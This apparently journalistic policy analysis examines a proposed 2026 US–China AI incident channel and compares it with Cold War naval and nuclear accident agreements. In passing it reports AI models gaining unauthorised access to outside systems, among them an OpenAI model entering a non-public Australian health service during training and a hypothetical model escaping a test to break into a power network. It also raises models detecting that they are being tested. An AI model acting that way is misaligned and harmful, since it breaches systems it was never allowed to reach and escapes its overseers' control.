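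Diplomacy may also explain part of the change. Trump and Xi planned several meetings in 2026 and needed subjects they could agree on. An incident channel requires little from either side, and neither has to give up a technology. Trump's position on regulation hardly changed. On the day of his September summit with Xi, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Roytburg.

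### What a channel can carry

The most obvious use is to alert the other side to an incident. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A quick message could identify the model, explain that nobody ordered the intrusion and provide technical details to help the company stop it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they first trust each other's strategic aims.

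But a government that had ordered the attack could also send the alert, to pass the attack off as an accident. The recipient would want evidence it could check, such as records of the model's actions. Supplying those records might reveal how the model works or how the developer monitors it.

The dialogue could also help the governments agree on terms, which unofficial talks have already begun to work on. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai where more than 30 American and Chinese participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what "loss of control" means. They worked through specific scenarios, which is a good way to find out whether people who use the same phrase would react to the same event.

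Test methods are harder to exchange. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The two sides could, for example, compare how they determine whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Cai warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States defined alone. China would therefore be more likely to accept an exchange in which Chinese institutes contributed their own tests.

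Nothing the governments have announced requires a developer to run a test, delay a release or let in an inspector. The channel could still affect practice indirectly, because officials who took it seriously would need laboratories to report accidents quickly enough for them to warn the other government. Incident reports under California's SB 53 go to a state emergency agency, so the federal officials who deal with China would need a reliable way to get them.

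### What counts as an incident?

By mid-November the governments had not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving one.

Recent accidents show why the trigger matters. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it involved an American company's agents and an American victim, so the United States could reasonably have decided that China did not need to know. In June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training and evaluation. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia had an obvious interest in hearing about this, but China's was less direct. A rule that covered only damage to the other country would exclude both accidents, even though Chinese laboratories could learn something from each about containing their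 own models.

A broader trigger would provide more lessons but also more false alarms. The governments could require an alert whenever a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system. But laboratories routinely test models for hacking, so officials would have to decide whether a brief escape with no damage was worth reporting. They would also have to decide whether to report an accident before they fully understood it, since a warning sent after a month-long investigation would come too late to prevent a crisis.

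Who staffs the line matters partly because of speed. Someone has to answer at any hour, understand a technical message and reach people who can act on it. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. A line between two trade negotiators could have the same problem if neither could quickly reach the laboratory involved.

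The Chinese post on the November agenda addressed what follows an alert, listing deadlines, the information to share and how to deal with a failure to report. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try out cooperation with China while the federal government moved more slowly. California has most of the leading American laboratories, but it cannot make commitments for the US military or intelligence agencies.

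### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Commentators often cite a Cold War naval agreement as a model. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes deliberately got in each other's way. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Such a collision could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

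The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972, set rules for commanders. They were not to stage mock attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. They had to give notice of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build.

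Dangerous encounters became less common, although better relations between the governments probably helped. In 1988, the agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage.

The agreement shows that rivals can reduce the danger of accidents while still competing. But it is a poor match for the AI channel. Naval officers could usually see the other ship, knew who commanded it and could tell whether it had broken a rule. An AI accident may happen inside a private data centre, and investigators may need weeks to identify the model responsible. The naval agreement also set rules for commanders' conduct, whereas the AI channel so far only provides for messages.

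Another Soviet-American agreement, from September 1971, is a closer parallel. It requires each government to notify the other immediately of an accident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons, and to maintain and improve its own safeguards as it thinks necessary.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | An accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon | A dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft | A "serious" incident, not yet defined |
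| Who communicates | The two governments | Commanders, then naval attachés | Not announced |
| Duty to act safely | Maintain and improve one's own safeguards | Follow set rules near the other side's forces | None announced |
| Review | Consultations when both agree | Every year | No regular schedule announced |

If the United States and China added a duty like the one in the 1971 agreement, each could choose its own precautions without accepting its rival's laboratory rules. The duty would be hard to enforce, but officials on each side could at least ask what the other had changed after an accident.

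The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter still collided in 2001. China suspended the talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It could also suspend an AI channel during a crisis, when the channel would be most useful.

### Are the talks worth having?

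Asia Society argues that, in addition to mistrust, the talks face a practical problem because neither government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to make decisions about national security and industry. In Washington, at least nine bodies share the job. China divides it among many bodies, including internet regulators, industrial planners, diplomats, the security services and the military. Officials could therefore agree on a test method without being able to make any laboratory use it.

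This is a serious reason not to expect much from the talks, but they could also help fix the problem. To name a contact point, a government has to decide which agency is in charge, a modest step that would be useful if an accident happened.

Critics in ChinaFile argue that Beijing will use the talks mainly to complain about export controls. The Geneva meeting gives this some support. In September, however, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks had excluded chips, and China still agreed to the dialogue. The United States then tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which went ahead anyway. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved. Keeping chips out of the talks deprives Washington of its strongest bargaining tool but has so far helped the AI talks survive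 that dispute.

The agreement also does nothing to slow either country down. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides would keep seeking an advantage and that the companies' lack of involvement was a weakness. At the UN in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more, including ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. An alert channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it would not ease the pressure on laboratory staff who feel they have no time for safety tests.

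Former American officials defend the talks by saying they give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is plausible even if the talks never produce a rule. American officials could learn which dangers Beijing takes seriously from the questions Chinese experts ask and the people Beijing sends. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States.

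However, if American officials present the talks as a way to find China's vulnerabilities, Chinese scientists will have good reason to say little about accidents in their own laboratories. Both sides would probably learn more from discussing accidents that are already public, since that gives away fewer secrets. They could begin with the Hugging Face attack and compare what each side has done to stop its own models from escaping.
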